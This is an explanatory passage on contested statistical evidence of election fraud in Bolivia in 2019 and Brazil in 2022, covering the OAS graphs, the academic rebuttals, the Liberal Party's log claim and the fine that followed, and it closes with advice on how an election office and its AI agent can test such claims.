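The day after the vote, the Organization of American States (OAS), which was observing the election, expressed "deep concern and surprise" at the change in trend. Its preliminary audit report of 10 November pointed to a sudden jump in Morales's share. Morales agreed to a new election that afternoon, but within hours the heads of the military and police asked him to resign, and he fled to Mexico. The final report, in December, attributed his first-round win to a "massive and unexplainable surge" in the last 5 percent of the count.

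Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, reproduced the OAS graphs and examined each claimed anomaly.

The jump in the preliminary report was real. Tally sheets kept arriving overnight after central staff had stopped verifying them, and in the morning the staff drew sheets at random from the backlog. Idrobo and colleagues illustrate the effect with 100 sheets on which the incumbent's share starts at 10 percent and rises by half a point per sheet. If staff verify the first 50 in order, the last of these shows 34.5 percent. The other 50 average 47.25 percent, so a random draw from them produces an average jump of nearly 13 points, even though no votes have been changed.

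The final report used a different cutoff, at 95 percent of the preliminary count, and the jump there came from how the OAS's consultant drew the trend line, which was to average nearby sheets. At a cutoff, such an average can use sheets from only one side. If a candidate's share rises steadily by one point with each 1 percent of the count, and each average covers 4 percent, the line will be two points too low just before the cutoff and two points too high just after it, so a smooth rise looks like a four-point jump. Using a standard method that allows for the slope, Idrobo and colleagues estimated a jump of 2.7 points, with a margin of error that easily included zero. The consultant's graph also left out the 4.4 percent of sheets that never entered the preliminary count, although the OAS said it had included them.

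A third graph showed Morales's share climbing steeply at the end of the official count, but somebody had sorted the times alphabetically, which put 7:01 p.m. directly after 7:01 a.m. The climb disappeared once the times were in chronological order. David Rosnick, an economist, found the error after the OAS posted its data in response to a draft of Idrobo and colleagues' paper.

Later sheets favoured Morales partly because voters with little schooling tended to support him and their tables took longer to report. Bolivia picks poll workers at random from the voters registered at each table, so where voters have little schooling, the poll workers often do too, and they take longer over the forms. Small delays mattered because nearly every table reported within four and a half hours. At the busiest time, a ten-minute delay moved a table from the 36th percentile of reporting times to the 46th.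 When Idrobo and colleagues controlled for education, region and how rural an area was, the trend towards Morales flattened considerably but did not vanish.

The OAS may simply be careless with graphs. After Honduras's 2017 election, which a right-wing incumbent won, the OAS cited graphs showing the same late swing in every region. According to Idrobo and colleagues, these appear to be the national trend reprinted 18 times. This earlier error counts a little against the suspicion that the OAS invented its Bolivian findings to remove a left-wing president.

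### Servers and tally sheets

Idrobo and colleagues do not claim that the election was free of fraud. Besides its statistical analysis, the OAS audit reported forged signatures, altered tally sheets and a manipulated results system. As CEPR acknowledges, the OAS complained that its critics neglected the flawed sheets and the "hidden servers" that had processed results. The complaint is fair, because a sorting error in a graph does not affect the evidence about who controlled the servers.

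CEPR's *Observing the Observers* accepts that the audit found many real problems with how officials ran the election, but finds no evidence that these problems altered the outcome. The best-documented problem is that the same person sometimes filled in more than one tally sheet at a voting centre. Auditors examined 4,692 of the sheets most favourable to Morales and identified 226 such cases from the handwriting (CEPR (2019)).

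At the average of about 178 valid votes each, those 226 sheets hold some 40,000 votes. Discarding them all would put Morales below the 10-point threshold only if he had led Mesa by about 96 points on those sheets. Such a lead is conceivable because the auditors chose from his strongest tables, but discarding every vote on a sheet because of its handwriting is an extreme remedy. One confident writer may have copied out correct totals for neighbouring tables. Investigators could check this by interviewing the poll workers and recounting any surviving ballots.

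Independent photographs of the sheets are potentially stronger evidence. Escobari and Hoover's 2024 article, in a passage reproduced by Idrobo and colleagues, cites a study of 1,004 photographed sheets that never entered the preliminary count. The study found that 12 percent recorded more valid votes than registered voters, and that 99 percent differed in some way from the official results. The 99 percent figure probably includes many trivial differences, and sheets with problems were more likely to miss the preliminary count. The useful figure would be how many votes the differences shifted, and to which candidate.

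### The continuing argument among researchers

Escobari and Hoover tried to measure the fraud directly. Morales's lead was 16.26 points larger on tally sheets reported after the halt than before it. When they compared voting tables within the same polling place, the gap shrank to 0.365 points. Across the roughly 982,000 votes reported after the halt, that gap amounts to about 3,600 votes, a tenth of the margin by which Morales avoided a runoff.

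Escobari and Hoover's much larger estimate, 2.5 percent of all valid votes, comes from comparing 2019 with the 2016 referendum on term limits, and they place most of that fraud before the halt. The comparison assumes that, without fraud, Morales's support would have changed similarly at early and late tables. Idrobo and colleagues reply that a widening political gap between town and countryside would make that assumption false. Escobari and Hoover also found a jump when 95 percent of sheets had been transmitted, but the 2016 votes from the same places jump at the same point, and they treat 2016 as an honest election. Rosnick (2022) similarly concludes that their methods detect fraud where none exists. Escobari and Hoover declined to share their code, so nobody has been able to reproduce their results exactly.

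Mebane (2019) used a separate statistical model and found that fraudulent votes were not decisive, which does not rule out some fraud. Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why* (2020) defended the OAS and argued that the late change "strains credulity".

The OAS's statistical claim has been discredited. It is still disputed whether officials altered enough tally sheets to move 35,000 votes, and the published statistics are probably not enough to settle the question. Morales's party won the rerun in October 2020 with 55.1 percent of the vote, but that was a different election with a different candidate. Security forces had killed 20 of Morales's supporters within a week of the change of government in 2019.

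### Brazil's repeated serial number

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential runoff to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on 30 October 2022. On 22 November, Bolsonaro's Liberal Party asked the national electoral court to invalidate the runoff votes from older voting machines, which made up nearly 60 percent of the total, according to *The request to invalidate ballots in the 2022 elections was rejected* (Melo, 2022).

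A week before the filing, the party's consultants, led by the engineer Carlos Rocha, set out the argument in a preliminary report, Partido Liberal's *Logs Inválidos das Urnas Eletrônicas* (2022). They began with the finding that, in municipalities with fewer than 100,000 voters, Lula had done better on older machines than on the 2020 model. They assumed that a machine's age should make no difference and searched the machines' activity logs for a fault. They found that the logs of every older machine listed the same machine identification number, 67305985. From this they concluded that nobody could match a log to its machine, that the older machines had run different software, and that the court should disregard their runoff results.

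The logs did repeat the number, but the inference drawn from it was wrong. The court's technical staff replied in *Resposta Técnica ao Requerimento do Partido Liberal* (2022) that each log also contains a "load code", created when officials prepare a machine for a particular polling section. The same code appears on that section's results sheet, beside the machine's true number, and before the vote the court publishes which machine it expects each section to use. Each machine also signs its files with its own digital key. The party's own consultants had noted that the logs name the municipality, zone and section, which are enough to look up the results sheet.

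The staff also explained the statistical pattern. Regional courts had mostly sent the new machines to particular municipalities to make maintenance easier, so comparing old and new machines largely meant comparing different places. A few states mixed the models within a municipality. An agent asked to test the claim should start there, because comparing neighbours who used different machines is much fairer.

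These answers came from the institution under accusation, so outsiders had reason to check them, and the published files allowed them to. They could not check everything, because Brazil's machines do not print a ballot for each voter, which rules out a sampling audit of paper ballots. Each machine prints a results sheet that officials post at the polling place. The sheet can expose a total that somebody changed later, but not votes that the machine recorded wrongly. A repeated number in a log cannot reveal such an error either, since it would appear whether or not the machine had recorded the votes correctly.

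### The first-round demand and the fine

Alexandre de Moraes, the court's president, gave the party 24 hours to extend its request to the first round, because voters had used the same machines in both rounds. Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian news site, pointed out that the party had won the largest blocs in both houses of Congress in the first round. The party instead asked the court to limit the investigation to the runoff and let any consequences for the first round follow if it found a malfunction.

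Moraes (2022) rejected the petition on 23 November. He noted that the party had not even challenged the runoffs for governor, which were held on the same day with the same machines. He fined the party's coalition R$22,991,544.60 for litigating in bad faith. This was 2 percent of the value he assigned to the case, about R$1.15 billion, which he calculated by multiplying the 279,383 challenged machines by the price of a new one, R$4,114.70. He also froze the coalition parties' public funding until they paid.

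The party said on appeal that it had never intended to cause turmoil, according to Congresso em Foco's *PL recorre de multa milionária imposta pelo TSE*. Its two coalition partners said nobody had consulted them, and Moraes released them from the fine. The full court unanimously upheld the fine on 15 December.

The demand was a good test of the argument, because a defect that invalidates votes must do so wherever it occurs. The fine is harder to defend in full. A party that tries to annul most of a national vote on grounds its own consultants had partly rebutted deserves a penalty, but one judge chose the formula for the fine and applied it a day after the filing. A smaller party with a sound technical complaint might now hesitate to bring it.

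### The Defence Ministry's audit and the criminal cases

Brazil's Defence Ministry sent the court its own review on 9 November 2022, reporting no fraud. The next day the ministry added that its review had not ruled out fraud either, citing limits on its access to the software. Almost no audit can rule out fraud entirely, so the ministry's statement is not evidence of fraud.

The criminal cases concerned a much wider plot to keep Bolsonaro in power. In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted him of attempting a coup, among other crimes, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. One of the five judges voted to acquit. Bolsonaro denied the charges, and his supporters objected that Moraes, an alleged target of the plot, had sat on the panel. Bolsonaro began serving the sentence that November. In October 2025 the panel also sentenced Rocha to seven and a half years, and voted to reopen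 the investigation of the Liberal Party's president, Valdemar Costa Neto. Because the verdicts concern what the defendants did and intended, an agent would not need them to check the claim about the logs. The load codes had been enough to settle that claim three years earlier.

### Handling a statistical claim during a count

An AI agent could test much of this quickly. It could rerun an analysis from the raw returns, look for errors such as a column sorted alphabetically, and try the same method on an earlier election that nobody disputes. It should ask for the data and code, and give little weight to the result if they are withheld.

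The office should also ask how many patterns the analysts tried. Between them, the OAS and Escobari and Hoover used four different cutoffs in Bolivia. If an honest count has a 5 percent chance of showing a "significant" jump at any one cutoff, and an analyst tries 20 independent cutoffs, the chance of finding at least one such jump is 64 percent. An AI agent told to look for anomalies could try thousands in a few hours, so the office should require the agent to record every test it runs.

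Very small probabilities deserve particular suspicion. A lawsuit over the 2020 election put the chance of Pennsylvania's late shift to Biden at one in a quadrillion. According to Idrobo and colleagues, the calculation assumed Biden would receive as many votes from late ballots as from early ones, although fewer than 10 percent of the ballots were late.

Election offices can prevent some of the suspicion. Before election day, the invented county could announce that the hills report last and publish how they voted in previous years. If its agent had to stop publishing results, the county should immediately say so and explain why. Bolivia's authorities failed to do this for nearly a day.

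If the board's majority replaced its lawyer's memo with a statistical one to argue that the late results from the hill precincts were impossible, the agent should rerun the analysis, attach its findings and keep those precincts in the total. If it found a precinct whose return differed from the results sheet posted on the door, it should report the discrepancy to the county's lawyer and the state at once, and ask staff to recount that precinct's ballots if state law allows.
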